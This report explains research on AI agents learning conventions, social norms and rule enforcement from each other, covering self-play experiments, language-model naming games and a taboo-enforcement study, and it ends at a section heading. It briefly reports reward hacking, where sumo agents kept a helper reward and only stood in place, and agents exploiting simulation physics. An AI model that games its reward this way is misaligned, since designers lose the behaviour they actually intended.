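# Learning social norms and humour through multi-agent training

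## What does it mean to learn norms or humour from other agents?

Multi-agent training is machine learning in which a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, change in response to its interaction with other agents, which may also be learning or may stay fixed. Its best-known successes came in games with a winner, such as backgammon, Go and the video game Dota 2. People who live together also shape one another's behaviour, and in doing so they develop agreed signals, manners, rules enforced by neighbours' disapproval, and a sense of what will make the others laugh, none of which any single person designed. This report is about whether artificial agents can learn such things from each other, and how an observer could tell that they had.

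### Agents, rewards and training

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does or says. A designer assigns a numerical reward to what happens, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In a long task, the reward may come only at the end. A simulated wrestler may make several hundred small movements before it wins, and the algorithm has to spread the credit for the win over all of them. The algorithm usually tries to maximise a discounted sum, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which γ is a little below 1, so that a reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay.

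For a language model, the actions are words. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one prompt, scores each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so the update makes the response that scored 6 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely. GRPO doesn't require anyone to write an example answer, but a person or an automated system has to score the responses.

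Self-play means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. It is a constant risk wherever the intended behaviour is hard to score.

Agents can also influence one another without training. In run-time interaction, they exchange messages while their weights stay fixed, and anything they learn lasts only as long as their context (the text the model is processing) or memory store.

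### Conventions and social norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in a 1969 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, a convention is a regularity in a group's behaviour, but not every regularity is a convention. Eating and sleeping, for example, are not. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reduces Lewis's idea to a game in which two players each pick A or B. Both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ, so the payoffs don't favour A over B. In the driving example, history or accident determines which side people use, and each driver then has a self-interested reason to keep to the same side as everyone else.

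Social norms differ from conventions, according to the philosopher Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). Following a convention suits both the individual and the group, but following a norm often means doing something people would rather leave to somebody else. Flatmates who share a bathroom, for example, all want it clean, but each would prefer that another cleaned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Bicchieri holds that a flatmate complies because she believes that enough of the others clean the bathroom and that enough of them expect her to clean it too. The others may also be ready to impose a sanction, which is a penalty or reward that one agent gives another for what it did, although some norms hold without sanctions. The sanctions Bicchieri lists range from praise and reputation to shaming, ostracism and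 ridicule.

Compliance with social norms is conditional on what others do. Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "everybody else did it" does not excuse an atrocity. She uses this difference to distinguish social norms from moral ones.

The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side cooperates or defects, shows exactly how norms differ from conventions. A lone defector gets the best outcome and the cooperator it exploits gets the worst. Mutual cooperation gives both players the second-best outcome, and mutual defection gives both the third-best. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players defect and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Bicchieri proposes that a working norm changes the players' preferences and so turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which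 mutual cooperation ranks best for both and defecting on a cooperator ranks only third. This account fits artificial agents awkwardly, because the designer fixes an agent's reward and living among other agents does not change it. Unless the designer builds in some regard for others, the pressure to cooperate has to come from what the other agents do to a defector.

An observer cannot identify a norm from behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tooth-brushing, which most people do every morning and would do whatever their neighbours did. Punishment is also ambiguous, because a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can punish a defector only by defecting, and an observer cannot tell from that move alone whether it was an offence or a penalty. Unlike anthropologists, experimenters who work with artificial agents can replace an agent's partners with others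 that behave differently and watch what it does. An agent that keeps cooperating among defectors is not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Adjusting to the new partners meets only half of her test, because the agent must also represent what others think it ought to do, which is much harder to establish in a neural network.

### Three sources of social behaviour

A language model can come to behave sociably by three routes, and from outside the results may look alike.

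One is imitation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of human text, in which people apologise, take turns, scold and joke, so a model that thanks its partner may only be continuing in that style. Pre-training also makes models resemble each other. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models from different companies are much alike because they pre-train on the same data. Two such models may agree without either having influenced the other.

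Agents can also learn norms or humour through multi-agent training, which changes their weights, so what they learn should carry over to a new conversation with a new partner. The remaining route is adaptation within a conversation, which should be lost once the context is cleared.

Given these differences, the most informative comparison is between the trained model and the same model just before the multi-agent stage, both with an empty context. Any behaviour already present in the earlier version came from pre-training or another step, such as training on human ratings. A difference between the two comes from the later training, but not necessarily from the other agents, since extra practice of any kind can help. A control model given the same amount of training on the same task without live partners would show whether the partners mattered. To detect adaptation within a conversation,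 an experimenter can compare early rounds with late ones, then wipe the history to see whether the change disappears.

A 2025 dispute shows how hard the separation is in practice. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected to an experiment that paired language models at random from a population and had each pick a label. Both models gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each model saw a record of its past rounds, and whole populations settled on a single label without direction. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful move. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would converge. The models in the experiment might therefore have been reproducing published research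 from their training text. Barrie and Törnberg added that the simulation cut each agent's list of labels down to the last one that had worked, which makes agreement more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked the models a similar question, every answer described a game against one opponent, not a population. A player who believed that and always stuck to the first label that worked would have blocked wider agreement, because different pairs start out on different labels. They also cited two results that a memorised script does not easily explain. Agents that showed no preference individually came to favour particular labels as a group, and a small committed minority could overturn a label everyone had settled on.

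In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues make a good case that the history of play affects the outcome. They don't rule out a role for pre-training, and they accept that a model might draw a sensible strategy from prior knowledge. Most likely, the models got their tendency to match each other from human text, and their interaction determined which choice they matched on. The models' weights never changed, so this debate has no bearing on multi-agent training. Barrie and Törnberg suggest a cleaner test using a game that no model could have read about, but they doubt that anything short of strict control over the training data would fully remove the problem.

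### Why people expected social skills from competition

OpenAI's early self-play experiments avoid that difficulty because their agents were not trained on any text. These experiments are also part of the reason researchers came to hope that multi-agent training could teach social skills.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, put pairs of simulated bodies, some humanoid and some four-legged, into a sumo ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000; after a draw both lost 1,000. A body that cannot stand will almost never win by luck, so training began with a helper reward for staying upright near the centre of the ring. The reward at step t was

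r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R,

where s_t is the helper reward, R is the reward for the result, and the bracketed term equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it. The weight α_t fell steadily to zero, typically within the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, after which only the result counted.

The wrestlers learned to brace themselves and to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent started charging, and its opponent stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out from the same study, the kicker darted left and right in front of the ball before shooting, although the reward had no term for feints. Some agents kept the helper reward throughout training. In the sumo ring they only stood and moved towards the middle, which is an example of reward hacking, and they lost to the agents that had trained mainly to win.

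Bansal and colleagues attributed the results to the way self-play adjusts its own difficulty. An equally skilled opponent is always a fair challenge, and as both sides improve, a simple ring becomes demanding. In *Competitive Self Play*, which announced the work, OpenAI's team wrote that it was increasingly confident that self-play would be a core part of powerful AI systems. Sutskever, a co-author of the paper, drew an evolutionary parallel in a talk that year. He suggested that once early humans were competing mainly with each other for standing in the tribe, being slightly more intelligent than one's neighbours became an advantage, and that this pressure never stopped. He admitted there that the scientific support for this was slender.

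The skills were also less general than they looked in the videos. A humanoid sumo agent that had never trained in wind withstood it better than one that had learned only to walk, lasting an average of 372 steps against 179 in the weakest wind tested, but its advantage shrank to 123 against 95 in the strongest. More important for social behaviour, agents that trained for a long time against one opponent specialised in beating it and did badly against opponents from another training run. The team addressed this by varying the opponents. Researchers can catch this failure with cross-play, which means testing an agent with people or with partners from a separate training run. The failure matters even more when agents are supposed to cooperate.

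Two years later, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, set teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Each hider earned 1 point while the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and the only other term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them in place as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers had expected no further strategies. By 380 million games, however, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which the simulation's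 physics happened to allow, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter.

Teammates also divided the work, often bringing one box each. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. In its account of the project, OpenAI wrote that agents adapting to one another might one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. It also reported that experience of hide-and-seek helped the agents only modestly on new tasks with the same objects.

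The wider hope rested on the finding that tool use, feints and the division of labour all emerged without being directly rewarded. Yet each helped agents win. A feint exploits what an opponent is about to do, and a shared shelter benefits every hider at once. No agent in either experiment had to give up an advantage because others expected it to, and none took a loss to punish a teammate who shirked.

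Sutskever was less enthusiastic about self-play in his second interview with Patel. He said it had interested him because it promised a way to make models using only computing power, without data. He now called the older kind of self-play, in which agents compete, "too narrow", though still good for negotiation, conflict, "certain social skills" and strategizing. He thought self-play was now used in related adversarial methods, such as debate and having one language model look for mistakes in another's work. This was his opinion in conversation, and he cited no experiment to support it.

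Two questions remain. Can agents learn norms this way, including norms that require the individual to give something up? And can they learn humour, even though a programmer can't write a rule for what is funny as they can for who wins a wrestling match?

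## How do agents settle on a shared convention?

A convention can begin when one choice gains a lead by chance. In the matching game, players from a large population meet in random pairs and choose A or B, earning 1 point each if they match and 0 if they don't. If a share p of the population uses A, a player who picks A matches with probability p and so earns p on average, while a player who picks B earns 1 − p. When p is one half, both choices earn the same. If chance lifts p to 0.55, A earns 0.55 and B earns 0.45, so players who want points switch to A, which raises p again and widens the gap. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead. An even split therefore doesn't last, and the population settles on one choice.

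No player can see p, however. Each knows only what happened in its own encounters. The naming game is the standard model of how a population can still reach agreement. Each agent keeps a list of words for one object. Two agents meet at random, and the speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has the word too, both agents delete every other word they know. If not, the hearer adds it. Suppose the speaker knows "mip" and "tol" and the hearer knows only "tol". If the speaker says "tol", both keep only "tol". If it says "mip", the hearer now has two words. In a simulated population, agents first invent words, then the words spread and compete, and finally one word is left, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli explain in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024).

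### Language models in the naming game

Ashery and colleagues then replaced these simple agents with language models in an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Barrie and Törnberg attribute its results to the models' training text.

The standard version had 24 agents, all running the same model, and ten letters to serve as names. At each step, two random agents each chose a letter simultaneously, under the payoffs of +100 and −50 already described. Each agent saw a record of only its last five encounters. The prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a population, so the agents had no reason to aim for agreement beyond the pair. The experimenters reshuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter so that the agents couldn't agree simply by all taking the first one.

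At the start of the game, the ten letters are equally popular, so a guess matches one time in ten and loses an average of 35 points (100 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.9 = −35). Guessing a letter gains points on average only once more than a third of the population uses it.

Populations of all four models settled on a shared convention. Those of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth population round, a measure of time that adjusts for the number of agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed on that measure, and so did populations with 26 names to choose from. The rise in successful matches closely followed the curve of the classical naming game. However, Ashery and colleagues note that an agent would sometimes accept a loss to reduce its partner's score.

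### Why some names win more often

Over many runs, the agents settled on some letters far more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. The favoured letters differed from model to model.

Individual preference partly explains which convention agents settle on. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly opened with A, and the population always settled on A. The main experiment left out A, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still favoured certain letters in their first choice. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no statistically detectable individual preference, yet their populations also favoured particular letters.

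To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, and at the second encounter M's share was 48.7 per cent. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. An agent kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after matching its partner and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after failing to match. At the third encounter, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent. The imbalance was clearest among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q chose M in 84.8 per cent of cases, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. The two percentages would have been the same if the agents had treated the letters alike.

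A lead of a few points is enough to start the feedback between popularity and payoff. Agents say M slightly more often, so M succeeds more often, and agents keep whatever has succeeded. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias because testing one agent with an empty memory does not reveal it. The underlying preference is still in the individual model, in how it reacts to particular histories. The population supplies those histories, and the feedback makes the slightly favoured option nearly certain to win. A model can therefore pass a test for bias when tested alone and still produce a biased group. The fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions cannot be the whole cause, since a version of Llama 3.1 without it already leaned to one side by the second encounter.

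### How a minority overturns a convention

Once all agents use the same name, every encounter succeeds and no agent has a reason to change. A committed minority, meaning agents that always use a different name whatever the outcome, can give the others a reason to switch. The minority's required size depends on how the other agents use their memories.

Take 24 agents who all say A, and replace six of them, a quarter, with agents committed to B. Suppose that each of the other 18 remembers five encounters and uses whichever name most of those five partners used. Such an agent goes over to B if at least three of its last five partners were committed. Treating each partner as committed with probability 0.25, the chance of this is

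P(3, 4 or 5 of 5) = 10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 ≈ 0.104.

The 10 and the 5 count the orders in which three or four committed partners can turn up among five. The sum comes to about one in ten, so roughly two of the 18 ordinary agents switch. With the six committed agents, eight agents now say B, a third of the population. Replacing one quarter with one third in the same sum raises the chance of switching to 21 per cent. About four of the 18 then say B, which makes ten agents in all and raises the chance to 35 per cent. At the next step half the population says B, and A soon disappears. Each switch makes the next more likely, even though the number of committed agents never changes.

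With only a tenth of the population committed, an agent's chance of switching at the first step is below 1 per cent, and B stalls at about 11 per cent of the population. Under this rule, the tipping point lies between 16 and 17 per cent. The calculation ignores random variation, which matters in a group of 24, and treats every set of five partners as an independent sample. The result also depends heavily on how many partners must say B before an agent switches. If the threshold were four of the last five, an agent would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of switching at the first step with a quarter of the population committed.

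The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. Ashery and colleagues started each population in full agreement, filled every agent's memory with successful encounters, and then introduced the committed agents. They counted the convention as overturned once 95 per cent of recent encounters were matches on the new name. For Llama 3, 2 per cent could be enough, which is a single agent in a population of 48. For Llama 2, the threshold reached 67 per cent, a majority of the population. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters and the others five. The threshold also depended on the name. A name that tended to win when populations started without a convention took more committed agents to dislodge than its rival did. Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on the weaker name switched to the stronger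 one without any committed agents.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the test on models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Conventions formed in ten of the twelve models. In a laboratory experiment with people by Centola and colleagues, conventions tipped once the committed group reached 21 to 25 per cent of the population. All seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold fell outside that range, with two tipping at 20 per cent and five needing 30 per cent or more. In another two models, committed groups of up to 40 per cent never overturned the convention. The estimates are coarse, since each is the smallest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

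Bin Tareaf also follows a single run encounter by encounter, in which six committed agents out of 24 won over the whole population in 162 interactions. The committed agents never changed, so in any mismatch with one of them, only the other agent could switch. Bin Tareaf chose this run because it converged and offers it only as an illustration. The run used Qwen3-32B, one of the two models that tipped when 20 per cent of agents were committed, so success at 25 per cent was to be expected.

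The critical mass needed to change a convention probably isn't fixed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites modelling work in which it depends on how encounters are grouped, and reports similar effects from network shape and agents' movement. In all the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other, which is true of few real groups.

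### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and compared eight ways of connecting them. In the four networks they call decentralised, only a few steps separate any two agents. The four they call centralised have tighter clusters or a more central core, and longer paths between distant agents. Agents remembered two, five or ten encounters. Each combination of network and memory length ran 18 times on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 encounters each.

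Neighbours usually learned to match. In the last 50 encounters of a run, the average success rate was between 85 and almost 100 per cent, depending on the combination. Agreement across the whole network was much harder. Most runs were down to three names or fewer within about 200 encounters, but only a minority had reached a single name by then. More names remained in use in the centralised networks and, in both kinds of network, when agents remembered more.

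A longer memory helped centralised networks settle faster but slowed decentralised ones. Centralised networks settled after an average of 926 encounters with a memory of two and 190 with a memory of ten, while decentralised networks took 419 and 615. A network counted as settled once the number of names stopped falling, so those that settled quickly with long memories often still had a different name in each cluster. An agent in a tight cluster keeps meeting the same name, and a long memory reinforces it. Agents that link two clusters meet and remember both names. They matched their partners less often than others in the same network, and a longer memory increased this disadvantage.

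Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. In fictitious play, an agent works out the share b of recent partners who used a name and expects 100b − 50(1 − b) points from it. In the simple form of reinforcement learning they used, an agent considers only the points it has earned by playing each name itself. If an agent plays M and its partner plays Y, fictitious play raises the value of Y, while reinforcement learning only lowers the value of M. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length. It is essentially the majority rule from the tipping example, applied to the few partners the agent remembers instead of the whole population.

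The rule does not seem specific to Gemini. When shown 240 histories from the runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same name as Gemini in 95.4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. But this test compares single decisions, and the Q and M experiment showed that small differences between models can grow in a population.

In many systems, the network depends on what the agents do, for instance when software routes messages between agents that gave similar answers. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested how such routing affects groups of ten agents that chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. They used models with public weights, so they could read the probability an agent gave to each label as well as the label it chose.

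The first experiments paired agents at random and varied how many past encounters they remembered. None of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement. When agents remembered three or ten encounters, every run reached agreement at some point, but some groups later lost it. Groups of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) were in agreement at the end of all 18 of their runs. Groups of the 14-billion model were in agreement at the end of only six, and they did worse with the longer memory.

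Next, Saab and Abdallah mixed four models in one population and paired only agents whose label preferences had been similar in the previous round. The groups agreed in the final round of 21 out of 189 runs, and none stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. The pairing rule also left some agents without a partner for long periods, so two control conditions separated the effect of this exclusion from the effect of meeting similar partners. Keeping the same participants in each round but shuffling their partners raised the number of successful runs to 31. Keeping only the number of pairs and drawing the participants at random raised it to 78, which suggests that most of the failures came from leaving the same agents out for long periods. Some mixed groups stayed divided even though the different models met often and each model could coordinate with copies of itself.

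### Did the models already know the game?

None of these experiments changed a model's weights. The agents adapted through the record in their prompts, which is why the groups without a record failed to settle on a convention. The experiments don't show why the agents used the record as they did, but Barrie and Törnberg attribute it to the training text. They doubted that disguising the game, for example with unusual characters as names, would stop a model from recognising its structure. They add that people can have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

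Bin Tareaf ran the most direct tests and revised the first conclusion from one of them. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could register one. In the five whose early play Bin Tareaf could examine, all of the first 20 encounters were matches, so the agents seemed not to need interaction to agree. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the winner was always the first on the list. When each agent received the names in a different order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name as before, so the models must have shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. The sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, now converged in only two runs of three and took at least 14 times as long. Even so, every model that converged was faster than the classical naming game, which needs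 a median of 2,076 interactions.

Changing the payoffs is a harder test because it makes the remembered answer wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so that it should refuse anything under 40. Of the twelve models, only the one specially trained in step-by-step reasoning did so consistently. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, close to the human cut-off, even though rejecting them would have earned it more. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points. In a prisoner's dilemma altered so that cooperation always had the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting in the last round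 makes sense in the ordinary game, where nobody can retaliate afterwards, but it had no benefit in this one.

The naming game also had a variant of this kind, which rewarded agents for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that conventions still formed and counts this as a sign of robustness. In the dispute about training text, however, the result suggests that the agreement comes from that text, because agents that keep agreeing when it loses them points are following a habit or a favourite name rather than the payoffs.

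Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to these problems, because it shuffled the lists and left out the letter A. In their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, they also cite the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned an agreed letter unprompted. A model that had learned to stick with a winning choice would have kept that letter. This is a good argument against a memorised strategy, but a weaker one against the influence of training text in general, which could also have produced a strong preference for one letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the objection may hold for other games. In informal trials of the ultimatum game, most models' explanations attributed their choices to the published literature.

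The tests are consistent with several causes acting together. The models already favoured certain names, and they probably also tended to copy recent partners. When the experimenters removed the obvious favourites, the outcome depended much more on the order in which agents met. Details irrelevant to the game could also change the outcome. When Bin Tareaf gave agents running on one model, Phi-3, their character description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs that produced a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero. These were small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

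### Vocabularies learned in the weights

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small neural networks to talk about colours and images without giving them any human words. Because these agents start with no knowledge of language, they can't be repeating what they have read. Unlike the language-model experiments, this is multi-agent training, since both agents can update their weights after an encounter.

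Two agents look at the same scene, for example three patches of colour. One is the speaker and has to direct the other to a particular object, the topic, with a single symbol. The speaker first calculates how similar each symbol is to each object, using associations that it has learned so far. It then prefers symbols that fit the topic and nothing else in view. The score for a symbol w and topic t is

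δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − max sim(j, w),

where j runs over the other objects, although training uses a smoothed version of the maximum. If two patches are blue, a symbol that means "blue" scores poorly for either of them. The listener receives the symbol and points to the object that fits it best.

A correct guess earns a reward of 1, and the speaker's update makes the successful symbol more likely in similar scenes. After a wrong guess, the speaker's weights stay as they were. The listener finds out which object was meant and adjusts its understanding of the symbol, so the work of adapting falls mainly on the listener. It also imitates. Training raises the probability that the listener will use the same symbol when it has to describe that object itself. The listener's total loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

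L = L_pred + 0.2 L_imit,

where the first term measures errors in pointing and the second measures how far the listener's own choice of symbol differs from the speaker's.

The training includes imitation because agents can understand each other without sharing a convention. One agent could say "mip" for red and another "tol", and if each learned what the other meant, they would succeed every time without sharing a word. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore measure both success, the share of scenes in which the listener points correctly, and conventionality, the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. They set the weight on imitation at 0.2 because that gave the best trade-off between the two.

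The method worked in large populations and on several sets of images, including celebrity faces and everyday scenes. Toquebiau and colleagues also found that updating after every encounter worked better than collecting encounters into batches, as most earlier work had done. The agents would keep their learned vocabulary without a record of recent play, whereas a language-model agent would return to its favourite letter if the history were cleared from its prompt. The more conventional a population's language was, the easier it was to learn.

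## How do agents come to obey and enforce rules?

A convention such as a shared vocabulary needs no enforcement, because an agent that uses the wrong word isn't understood and does worse as a result. A rule against taking more than one's share is harder to maintain, because an agent gains by breaking it. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* therefore describes enforcement as a way of offsetting that gain.

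### When obedience pays

Suppose that breaking a rule earns an agent 1 point and that a punishment costs it 4. If the others punish a share p of violations, the average violation earns 1 − 4p, which is negative only when p is above 0.25. At a rate of 20 per cent, an agent that breaks the rule 100 times gains 100 points and loses 80. At 30 per cent it loses 120, and would have done better to obey. In general, compliance is worthwhile when

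p × c > g,

where c is the cost of the punishment and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

The condition gets stricter if agents sometimes punish the innocent. If an obedient agent is punished with probability q, obeying only reduces the risk of punishment from p to q, so deterrence requires (p − q) × c > g. If q is 10 per cent, the others must punish more than 35 per cent of violations instead of 25 per cent.

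*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition, for games in general, under which sanctions resolve a cooperation dilemma. Such a dilemma exists when an agent can earn more by deviating while everyone else cooperates. The other agents' sanctions resolve it if they reduce the agent's payoff from deviating below its payoff from cooperating.

An agent that learns by trial and error does not calculate p, so it must be penalised often enough, and soon enough after the offence, for its training to connect the two. The group must also contain agents that are able and willing to punish.

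### Why would anyone punish?

Suppose that in a group of ten, preventing a violation saves each member 0.5 points, and whoever carries out the punishment loses 2. The group gains 5 points and loses 2, but the punisher gains only 0.5 and bears the whole loss, so it ends up 1.5 points worse off. The temptation to free-ride has therefore moved from obeying the rule to enforcing it, since each member would like somebody else to punish. If they all hold back, p falls to zero and agents again gain by breaking the rule.

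Sarkar and colleagues call such third-party punishment a fundamental puzzle in research on human origins, because it requires a sacrifice from the punisher and brings them no direct benefit. One possible answer is to punish those who fail to punish, but that also requires someone to make a sacrifice. Designers of artificial agents can solve the problem more easily by rewarding the punisher.

Agents that are willing to punish must still agree on what to punish. According to the folk theorem in game theory, patient players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain any cooperative outcome by punishing those who deviate from it. Many punishment schemes would therefore work, and settling on one is another coordination problem, like choosing a name in the naming game. Human groups also have informal rules about how to enforce their norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations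 through social observation* calls these rules metanorms. Metanorms vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people can learn them.

### The poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, rewarded agents for punishing rule-breakers and studied how the group learned to enforce and obey the rule.

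Their agents forage for berries in a small two-dimensional world. Eight agents from a population of twelve play in each 1,000-step episode. Each agent has its own neural network, which starts with random weights and receives only the pixels around the agent. Eating a berry earns 4 points, and there are enough berries for everyone. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps. From then on, each berry the agent eats earns 1 point instead of 4. By that time the agent has eaten plenty of other berries, so training is unlikely to link the harm to the poisonous one.

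Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. Under a taboo, an agent that eats the forbidden berry changes colour in the view of the others, though it cannot see its own mark. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- no rule, so that no agent is ever marked and punishing always loses points;
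- a useful rule, which makes the poisonous berry taboo;
- the useful rule plus a pointless one, which makes a harmless berry taboo as well.

In principle, these payoffs make the taboo easy to enforce. A berry is worth 4 points and a punished agent loses 35, so eating a forbidden berry is no longer worthwhile once the others punish about 11 per cent of offences. The true threshold is probably lower, since permitted berries are plentiful. The shooter gains points on average if more than four in seven of the agents it hits are marked. But a network starts with random weights, so it must first learn to recognise a marked agent, chase it and aim.

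The agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, but never without a rule. They learned the necessary skills in a definite order. First they stopped shooting at unmarked agents, which only lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked ones, so punishments rose. They began to eat fewer forbidden berries only after that, and punishments fell again because there were fewer offenders. After the early learning, groups with a taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even counting the points lost through punishment.

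### Why a pointless rule helped

For part of the training, the groups with the pointless rule earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found that, in the fourth, fifth and sixth, total reward was higher with two taboos than with one. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

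The explanation is that a second forbidden berry gives agents more practice at punishing. Early in training, it leads to more offences and so more marked agents to shoot at. Hunting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice on the pointless rule carries over to the useful one. Obedience doesn't transfer in this way, because an agent must learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. But as other agents get better at punishing, penalties follow offences more quickly and reliably, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one, although their world contained twice as many.

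Two further analyses support this account. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the pointless rule added, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could have been due to chance. Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone, to separate what each had learned from how its companions were behaving at the time. They took agents from various stages of training and put each one, with its weights fixed, in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to shoot a marked player and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

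The extra rule makes agents give up a harmless berry, and enforcing it uses up points. Each successful punishment takes 35 points from the offender, while the shooter loses 20 and gains 35, so the group loses 20. In a preprint of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) point out that the pointless rule consistently reduced poisoning but raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. They suggest that maintaining the rule may have used up too much reward, or that the agents had learned clumsy ways to avoid poison, such as moving more slowly. If practice is what matters, a designer could presumably provide it with less loss of reward, for example by giving agents marked dummies to shoot at before they meet each other.

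The agents learned to enforce and obey the norm, but the designers supplied it. They decided which berries were taboo, made every offence visible by changing the offender's colour, and set the reward for punishing it. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared what was unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced it. They acknowledge that they gave their agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve. They expect that if agents were also marked for failing to punish, others would learn to punish that too, but their simulation has no such rule. To the agents, the harmless berry and the poisonous one are simply two colours that get an agent punished, and punishing a marked neighbour earns 15 points. An agent could behave this way without representing what others think it ought to do, which is the harder half of Bicchieri's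 definition of a norm.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

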